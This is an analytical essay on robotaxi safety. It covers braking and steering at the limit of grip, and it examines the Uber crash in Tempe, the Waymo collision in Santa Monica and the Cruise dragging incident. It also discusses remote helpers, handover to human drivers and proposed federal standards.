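A closed course removes much of what makes driving hard. Ackerman notes in *Stanford's Autonomous Racer Hits 120 MPH on the Track* that Shelley followed GPS and could not handle traffic or unfamiliar places. MARTY's path was set before it started. The Abu Dhabi cars had to detect rivals up to 200 m away and use laser and radar to find their position where satellite signals failed, but all the cars on the track were travelling in the same direction. None of these programmes tested whether a car could recognise a pedestrian between two vans or judge whether she was about to step out.

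The tests are better evidence about the control system itself. Driving near the limit exposes errors that ordinary driving hides, including errors in the vehicle model. A linear tyre model and a brush model agree closely at small slip angles, so a car could drive in town for months with no sign of which one its controller uses.

The other is delay in the steering and brakes. If the steering responds 0.1 seconds later than the software assumes, it makes almost no difference in a long motorway bend, where the steering angle hardly changes. But in the emergency swerve at 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 m further before it starts to turn, nearly three times the half-metre margin the calculation allowed. Mick Kritayakirana, who wrote Shelley's racing controller, said the team spent a lot of time "trying to make the car listen to what we command". The Munich team had a similar problem with its carbon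 brakes, which work poorly when cold, and wrote a controller that warmed them by applying light pressure.

The method behind these corrections transfers to other cars and roads more easily than the numbers do. The delay in a racing car's brakes is a poor guide to the delay in a family car's, and a grip map of the Yas Marina circuit doesn't apply to streets in Munich. A robotaxi company would have to repeat the measurements on its own vehicle, with worn tyres and a full load of passengers.

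Winter driving by robotaxi companies tests perception and caution, but seldom what the car does after it has lost its grip, which was the purpose of the Arctic trials. Waymo has driven in the snow in Michigan since 2017. On a public road, the first difficulty is often seeing, because snow covers lane markings and falling flakes reflect the laser. Once the software recognises the conditions, it can slow the car, or the company can suspend the service, since bad weather can lie outside the operational design domain.

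Fleet data cannot easily fill that gap. Spielberg, who went on to work at the robotaxi developer Motional, argued in his 2022 talk that companies should use their abundant data to improve control. One of Motional's public data sets contains 1,500 hours of driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. But a tyre's maximum grip is hard to estimate until the tyre is using at least half of it, and a robotaxi that drives well rarely uses that much. A few days of driving on a frozen lake could therefore provide more useful information about sliding than all 1,500 hours.

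## Whether control systems must be understood at their limits

A robotaxi that drives well rarely uses half of its tyres' grip, so its makers may wonder why they should study the other half. The argument from Gerdes's laboratory has four steps:

1. A vehicle owes other road users any reasonable avoidance of which it is physically capable.
2. It can avoid some collisions only by braking or swerving close to the handling limit.
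3. Nobody can trust a controller there if its engineers have validated it only in ordinary driving.
4. Engineers must therefore model and test their controllers at the limit.

The steps of the argument fit together well enough, but saying that control systems "must" be understood at their limits leaves open how much effort this work deserves. Engineers who spend time testing on a skid pad have less time to improve pedestrian detection.

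If the argument is right, whether a collision is unavoidable depends partly on the car's design. A collision is unavoidable only for a particular car, with particular software, from a particular moment onwards. A manufacturer that caps braking below what the tyres could supply makes more collisions unavoidable, and then needs rules for choosing between victims in collisions that full braking would have prevented. Making the software wait before it acts has the same effect, and Uber's test programme both capped braking and imposed such a wait.

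### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

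The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer round her on the right. With 1.2 seconds left, it placed her fully in the car's path, too late to avoid her by steering.

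Uber defined an emergency as one requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

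The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Tempe police calculated that the car could have slowed at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was about 22 m from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. The table gives rough estimates of how fast it would have been going when it reached her if it had started braking then.

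| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her |
| --- | --- |
| None until the last 0.2 seconds, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| Up to 0.92 g, building up at 20 m/s³ | 15 mph |

Removing the one-second wait would have achieved little by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, longer than the car had. This limit, probably the least conspicuous of Uber's settings, made the most difference.

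Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo simulated how the system would have responded to 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

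Earlier recognition would have helped even more. Steady braking at less than 2 m/s², which uses about a fifth of the available grip, would have stopped the car in time if it had begun when the radar first detected the woman. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which identified her at 88 m and began braking early enough to prevent the collision.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It also found that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second wait, let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact. It had also left Volvo's system switched on and cut its top test speed to 25 mph.

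The Tempe crash is strong evidence that a few numbers in a program can make a collision unavoidable. It gives less support to the idea that engineers need to take cars to race tracks, because a braking system already on sale could probably have prevented the death or made the impact much less severe.

### Braking hard for nothing

Uber's one-second wait was a poor solution to a real problem. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Robotaxi companies still have this problem. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes workplace safety records that TechCrunch obtained, which list at least 24 injuries to test drivers, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025.

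Drivers for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told TechCrunch that their cars sometimes braked for debris that did not exist, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Necessary braking can also injure people, as when a Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work.

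Sudden braking also puts people behind the vehicle at risk. Fortune (2024) reported that Zoox was under federal investigation after its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Zoox issued a recall over abrupt braking in 2025, but its test drivers said the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures do not show how often the test car had braked without good reason.

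Hard braking is justified when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the harm it is expected to cause. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, B the harm that braking hard would prevent if the hazard is real, and C the expected harm from the braking itself. The car should then brake hard when p · B is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/B. Suppose hard braking would spare a pedestrian a 30% chance of serious injury but carries a 0.3% chance of seriously injuring somebody. The car should brake hard if there is more than a 1% chance that the pedestrian is real. If a lorry is following closely and C rises to 3%, the threshold is 10%.

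A duty to use "any reasonable avoidance" therefore can't require the hardest manoeuvre the tyres allow every time the sensors detect something odd. Reasonable avoidance depends on how certain the detection is and what traffic is behind the car. But the thresholds in this example are low, so uncertainty does little to justify doing nothing. Uber's software could have braked moderately during the second it spent checking. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second reduces the speed by nearly 7 mph and is much less likely to hurt anyone inside than the hardest manoeuvre would be.

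False alarms also limit how much a company can use skilled control. If the software often brakes for debris that isn't there, its engineers have good reason to restrict the brakes, which makes the car less capable when the hazard is real. Better perception would let them relax those restrictions.

### How many crashes depend on grip

Hsu cites an estimate that stability control reduces single-vehicle crashes by 36%, which suggests that skidding contributes to at least a third of such crashes in cars without it. The share should be much smaller for robotaxis, which are designed to keep to speed limits and have mostly operated in cities with little ice.

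Waymo's figures support this. In the company's own comparison up to December 2025, its cars had two single-vehicle crashes involving an injury, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 46. If its cars were often sliding off the road, those crashes would appear in this category. Front-to-rear crashes made up 57 of the 111 injury crashes it lists. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined a set of Waymo crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo car made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious, as when one stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

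However, these categories record what a car hit, and grip also affects how hard it hits. Once a car is braking fully, the available grip determines the impact speed, even if the car never skids. To find out how often this matters, investigators would need to know how much grip was available in each crash and how much of it the car used in the last second or two.

The argument requires only that some collisions depend on grip, and some clearly do. But a company deciding where to assign its engineers also needs to know how many do, and few of today's robotaxi collisions appear to involve a loss of control.

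### What anti-lock brakes and stability control already do

A planner can send a braking command to the vehicle's brake controller and rely on the anti-lock and stability systems to prevent skidding, without managing each tyre itself. Carmakers have long tested these systems on ice. For an emergency stop in a straight line, the planner can request full braking, so validating its own controller at the limit may seem unnecessary.

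This objection works well for straight-line braking, but less well for manoeuvres that involve steering. Anti-lock brakes help a car make good use of the available grip, but they can't give the planner the stopping distance in advance. Stability control acts only after the car has left its intended course, and it can't add grip. A planner choosing between braking and a swerve with half a metre to spare needs an estimate of what the car can do before it chooses.

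Separate safety systems can also interfere with each other. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because both used radars on the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between two sets of emergency commands. They later changed the frequency of Uber's radars and agreed when each system would take priority. Ordinary driving would probably not have exposed the conflict between commands, because it arises only when both systems try to brake hard at once. A similar conflict could occur if stability control braked one wheel while the automated system was steering to correct the same slide.

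Engineers therefore need to test the complete vehicle, including its standard safety systems, in emergencies. They can do much of this on a closed course with a few different surfaces and moving dummies. That is much less demanding than teaching a car to drift, and it seems to be all the argument requires of a company whose cars drive at city speeds.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger outside a primary school in Santa Monica turned left and drove north at 17 mph. The weather was clear and the road dry. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV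 in front. The Waymo car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The company says its car hit her at under 6 mph and that a modelled human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If those speeds are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

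The comparison starts with both drivers travelling at 17 mph, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) announces an investigation that also covers whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" before that point. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects to calling such a crash unavoidable without asking how a careful driver would have responded to the surroundings. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

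A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed might have mattered. If the car braked at 7 m/s² and the girl appeared at the same distance ahead whatever its speed, the robotaxi would have stopped just short of her from about 16 mph, and the slower-reacting human driver in Waymo's model from about 13 mph. A driver with ordinary reflexes who had slowed down for the school could therefore have done better than the robotaxi did at 17 mph.

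The speed limit was 25 mph where the collision happened, but the car had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph, it covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. If this calculation is roughly right, the car would not have hit her had the 15 mph zone extended another 40 feet and the car obeyed the limit.

Under the same assumptions, braking at 8 m/s² instead of 7 would also have stopped the car just in time from 17 mph. So driving about 1 mph slower would have had the same effect as braking 1 m/s² harder. A lower speed is much easier to program, and it also helps on a wet road, where the car may not be able to brake at 8 m/s².

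### Slowing down before the emergency

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, argued in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that a prudent automated vehicle should usually drive carefully enough to avoid dilemmas, or to be able to soften the impact if they arise. He gave stopping quickly as an example, which again depends on good control.

In Santa Monica, slowing from 17 to 13 mph for 100 m would have added about 4 seconds, a delay worth accepting outside a school at drop-off time. But a car can't drive everywhere as if a child were about to run out. If it had to be able to stop for anyone who stepped out 5 m ahead, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², it could pass parked cars at no more than about 25 km/h. A street lined with parked cars and a 50 km/h limit would then take twice as long to drive. Few cities would accept that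 on every main road, so some emergencies will still happen at speeds where the car can't stop in time.

Good control and low speed can also substitute for each other. With braking capped at 4 m/s², the car in this example would have to slow to about 19 km/h to be equally safe. A manufacturer that can rely on its cars' brakes can therefore offer the same protection with less delay, and one that has not tested them should make its cars drive more slowly.

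The duty in the first step of the argument should cover how a vehicle approaches a hazard as well as how it responds in an emergency. If a vehicle must avoid people whenever it reasonably can, it must also pass a queue of cars outside a school at a sensible speed. Thornton, from the same laboratory, tried to calculate such a speed in work on hidden crossings. The argument goes wrong only if a car's ethics are judged by how it responds after somebody has stepped out.

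### Flooded roads, smoke and crash rates

Many recent failures had little to do with braking skill or speed. Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after several of its robotaxis drove into flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. A few months later, Zoox recalled more than 100 vehicles because their software could not identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency scene. Waymo has also recalled cars for entering closed roads and construction zones.

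The software gave these cars no instruction to stop, so a better tyre model would not have helped. Water reduces grip, but a car that recognises a flooded street can stop before it reaches the water, while its tyres still grip normally. In the school bus violations, the cars also had plenty of grip, but they applied the wrong rule or acted on wrong information.

Despite these failures, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The study covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police, 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 85% fewer involving a single vehicle.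 The overall rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

This is better evidence than Waymo's own statistics because the researchers were independent and tried to correct for differences in reporting. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the accounts of the companies' crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported.

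The result still depends on only 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Even if every judgement about reporting was correct, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%. Compared with human drivers, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

More recent figures are less independent. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) cites Waymo's claim of 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries over more than 220 million miles. In January 2026, before the insurers' study, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) argued that nobody yet knew the answer. That now seems too sceptical for Waymo, at least on ordinary crashes.

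It remains a fair description of the other companies. The insurers' researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company had supplied its driverless mileage. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles for Tesla's fleet in Austin, all with a safety monitor on board. That is about one crash per 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Tesla had to report minor collisions that a person would not report to the police.

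Waymo's record suggests that a fleet can prevent most ordinary crashes by driving cautiously and avoiding the lapses caused by alcohol, fatigue and phones. It is much weaker evidence of how the cars would handle emergencies at the limit of grip. Scanlon (2021) points out that severe collisions are too rare for a company to learn much about them from road mileage alone, and that Waymo's cars had none in 6.1 million miles in 2019. A fault in how a car combines hard braking with steering could therefore go unnoticed for years in a fleet with an excellent safety record, although a few days of staged emergencies might reveal it.

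## What the vehicle should do when it cannot cope, and who may overrule it

Staged emergencies can show how well a car brakes and steers when its tyres are about to slide, but tyre grip is only one of its limits. The car would also be outside its operational design domain if fog came down on a road where its makers had approved it to drive only in clear weather. Its software may also be unable to identify something it meets, such as the smoke that led to Zoox's recall.

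### How a car detects its limits

A car can detect a loss of grip from its own motion, as stability control does, but only once the tyres have started to slip.

Leaving the design domain is often easier to foresee. The software can compare the car's position with a map and check its rain sensors, and the company can take the fleet off the road before a storm. But a burst water main or a power cut can happen without warning in the middle of the approved area.

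Recognition failures are the hardest to detect, because software that overlooks a hazard cannot report it. Repeated changes in an object's classification can serve as a warning, as they could have in Tempe. But software can also assign high confidence to a wrong classification, and then it gives no warning.

A car that cannot continue its trip is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping. The name is misleading. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the engineering definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so another action might carry less risk.

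Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, released an investigation that includes its rules for choosing a stop. Its software continuously checked the car for malfunctions and ranked the result in five degraded states:

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless fault, full driving ability | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, then returns to the depot |
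| 3 | Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse the fault, the sooner the car stops and the fewer places it can stop. This is sensible when the computer is failing, since a car that can barely steer should not keep driving to find a parking space. But stopping in lane, which is fairly safe on a quiet street, is dangerous just past a bend on a fast road. The ranking also covers only malfunctions, so a car whose parts all work but whose software has misinterpreted the scene does not count as degraded.

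### The woman under the Cruise car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside set off at a green light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

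Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

The car's sensors had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and identified her correctly until the Nissan hit her but only intermittently afterwards. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but it checked only whether either path would cross the car's. She landed about 6.5 m ahead of the point of impact, 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculated that the software would have had to start braking at that moment to avoid her. It sent the command half a second later, when she was about 2 m away. To stop in that distance, the car would have had to brake at about 17 m/s², roughly twice what good tyres can supply on a dry road.

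Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation of the last moment for braking, which came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. Koopman is harsher, noting that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Californian law requires drivers to take care around pedestrians in crosswalks, and to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep them safe.

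To identify which part of the car had hit something, the software checked where nearby objects had been just before the impact. The laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

Cruise had programmed the car to pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision, rather than make the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal one. The car was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software looked for another place to stop. The car had been stationary for about a twentieth of a second when it moved off again.

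The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman underneath it. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. Her body resisted the car's movement, making one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The software mistook the mismatch for a mechanical fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

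According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed put if either its record of the impact or its map had been correct. Koopman proposes a remedy that depends on neither. After a collision, the car would wait for a remote helper and would not move until the software knew where every vulnerable person was, including anyone under the car. Waiting a minute or two blocks a lane, but what happened in San Francisco was far worse. Exponent also accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

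The investigation needs to be read with some caution because the law firm that led it was working for both Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024) observes that the firm's report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report shows Cruise in the best possible light. The speeds and times come from the car's records, so the doubt applies mainly to judgements, such as what a reasonable driver could have avoided.

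Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with the same defect driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks. Cruise's corrected software would have kept the car still.

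### Stopping in the wrong place

Koopman suggests that criticism of cars blocking traffic may have influenced Cruise's decision to make its cars pull over. In August 2023, a long line of them had stopped and clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had documented 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews that year, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. She described cars that stopped in front of fire stations, ran over hoses and froze at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes.

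A car should usually stay put if it has just hit something, but move if it is in front of a fire station. No fixed rule about stopping works in both cases, so the car must recognise what is happening around it to choose correctly. D'Amato and colleagues' condition that an emergency manoeuvre end lawfully or in a safe state also depends on the car recognising its situation.

Stopping causes a different problem when many cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars sat at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and some blocked emergency vehicles, according to Legal Reader. Waiting at a dark junction is a sensible precaution for one car, but several hundred cars doing so can halt traffic, and they may all need help at the same time.

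Suppose a fleet of 500 cars normally sends 100 requests for help an hour, and each takes a helper two minutes. On average, three or four helpers are busy, so 20 should be enough in normal conditions. If a power cut makes every car send a request at once, the 20 helpers need 50 minutes to deal with them all. Programming the cars to treat a junction where the traffic lights are out as a four-way stop, as human drivers generally do, would be better than hiring more helpers.

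Other cars have driven into emergency scenes. Legal Reader describes a Waymo car that entered an active police standoff in Los Angeles and another robotaxi that entered a scene in Atlanta where officers were dealing with an armed person behind a barricade. After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance. Local police had been trained for this and moved the car without much delay.

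### Whether a car should hand over before a crash

The police in Austin overruled a car that was standing still. Gerdes and Thornton ask the harder question of whether a moving car that predicts a collision should return control to its driver. Every automated vehicle they knew of in 2016 had an emergency switch, or "big red button", that let the driver take over at any time. Under Asimov's laws, by contrast, a robot must obey people only if doing so doesn't lead to someone being harmed.

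The case for human authority is that people are better at interpreting unusual scenes. Somebody in the Cruise car would almost certainly have realised it had run over a woman. Koopman thinks a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps slowed the car before it hit her. People may also be more willing to ride in a car they can stop.

The car can see in every direction and often sees better in the dark than the driver, who may have been reading. Time is an even bigger obstacle to handing over control. Research that Exponent reviewed found that drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected one at night. In the pedestrian example, a car that brakes fully hits the woman at 16 km/h, while one that hands over control reaches her in one second, still at 50 km/h, before the driver has touched the brake.

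A last-second handover would also let a manufacturer claim that a human was driving at the moment of impact. The operator in Tempe took the wheel before impact, but too late to make a difference.

Gerdes and Thornton write that ultimate authority must lie with either the machine or the human, and note that aircraft makers have tried both. For cars, dividing authority seems better. A person could have the right to stop the car or take over when there is time, while the car keeps braking through an emergency until the driver is clearly in control. The right to stop needs limits, since a passenger who panics on a motorway could cause a crash by stopping the car in a fast lane.

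### Drivers who had to relearn the steering

A driver's attention is not enough to make a handover safe. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016), Russell, Harbott and colleagues, including Gerdes, tested what happens when the steering responds differently from the last time the driver held the wheel.

In the procedure Kubota (2016) describes, twenty-two people drove a 15-second course on a track, a straight followed by a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. They did four runs with normal steering, then ten with altered steering, then six more with normal steering. The main alteration changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so turning the steering wheel by 15° turned the front wheels by 7.5° instead of 1°. This imitated the more sensitive steering of a car at higher speed.

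If a car neither understeers nor oversteers, its sideways acceleration for a given steering angle grows with the square of its speed, so a 7.5-fold change is like speeding up from 40 to about 110 km/h.

The researchers told the drivers about the change in steering ratio and let them try it on the straight. The drivers still steered very differently from before and wobbled the wheel as they corrected themselves. When the normal ratio came back, they turned the wheel too little at first. Nobody missed the lane change. Drivers needed no such period of adjustment when only the heaviness of the steering changed. The researchers' explanation is that knowing about a change differs from having learned the movements for it, which takes practice.

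These drivers were alert and had warning, so the experiment separates the difficulty of steering from the difficulty of paying attention. A driver who looks up from a phone would face both difficulties. However, the test used an experimental car and one simple manoeuvre, and the researchers say designers would need to study their own handover methods in detail.

Watching the road may not prepare a driver to take over. People who are steering use optic flow, the motion of the scene past them, to adjust to changes in speed. Mole, Markkula and colleagues, in *Drivers Fail to Calibrate to Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, report that this adjustment fails while the car is driving itself. A planned handover might therefore go better if the car first slowed to the speed at which the driver last steered. A handover at the limit of grip would be about the worst case, because a sliding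 car responds to steering very differently from how the driver remembers.

### Remote helpers

A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so companies employ people to assist the cars from a distance. Their powers can be limited to answering a question, as in the school bus case in Austin, or approving a route round an obstruction. Steering the car remotely is a much bigger responsibility, because the helper has to react to everything on the road.

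Delay makes remote driving dangerous at normal speeds. Suppose the signal delays and the remote helper's reaction time add up to two seconds. In that time a car travels 28 m at 50 km/h, but less than 3 m at 5 km/h. A helper can therefore guide a car slowly out of a junction, but can't brake in time for a child who runs into the road in normal traffic.

Even a fast connection to a remote helper may achieve little, as the Cruise case shows. The company's helpers were contractors in Arizona, and nobody was watching the car continuously. According to Koopman's timeline, they were connected within five seconds of the impact, with slightly delayed video, but the car had started moving less than two seconds after it. The dragging ended at 8.8 seconds. To shorten it, a helper would have had to understand the scene and send a command in about four seconds, so the software needed to wait for a helper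 before moving the car.

The helpers could see and hear that the car had hit somebody, but Cruise first classified the event as a minor collision. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no evidence that Cruise or its contractors did. When emergency crews arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the helpers to keep the car still.

A company should answer for its helpers' mistakes as it does for its software's, because it chooses what the car asks, what the helper can see and how long the helper has to reply. The helper in Austin was wrong about the bus, but the company had also designed a car that would pass extended stop arms if a helper said it could. A safer design would require a helper's permission but still let the car refuse when its own sensor data conflict with the helper's answer. This would also reduce the damage an intruder could do with a helper's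 access, a risk Legal Reader raises about Waymo's overseas staff.

The authorities punished Cruise at least partly for concealing what happened. According to FreightWaves, the company admitted filing a false report that left out the dragging and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. California had already suspended the company's driverless permit.

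### Testing the exceptions

In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to robotaxi developers about cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and flashing lights. Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* quotes him as saying that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that companies had until the end of the month to propose solutions, but that the letter set no specific penalties.

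The same government is considering rules that would let companies build cars without steering wheels or pedals. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* asks how a firefighter could disable or override such a car. The objection seems fair unless the rules also require another control that crews can find quickly and that works when the car has lost its connection.

NHTSA also said in July that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog. An opinion piece there argues that the standards should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving. Crash rates like the insurers' figures for Waymo do not count blocked ambulances. Under the opinion piece's proposal, manufacturers would have to identify conditions in which normal driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or other people's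 safety, and demonstrate what the car does in them, including when its confidence drops. They would also have to define what remote helpers may authorise, keep a record of it, and show how quickly that authority can be withdrawn.

The weak point is that manufacturers would draw up the list. Cruise's staff described the October collision in San Francisco with terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical", so they would probably not have included it. Regulators should add their own cases, taken from incident reports and defined broadly. For example, a test could require the car to stay still after touching a soft object low on the ground until somebody has checked. That would have covered the San Francisco collision without anyone having to foresee the Nissan's part in it.
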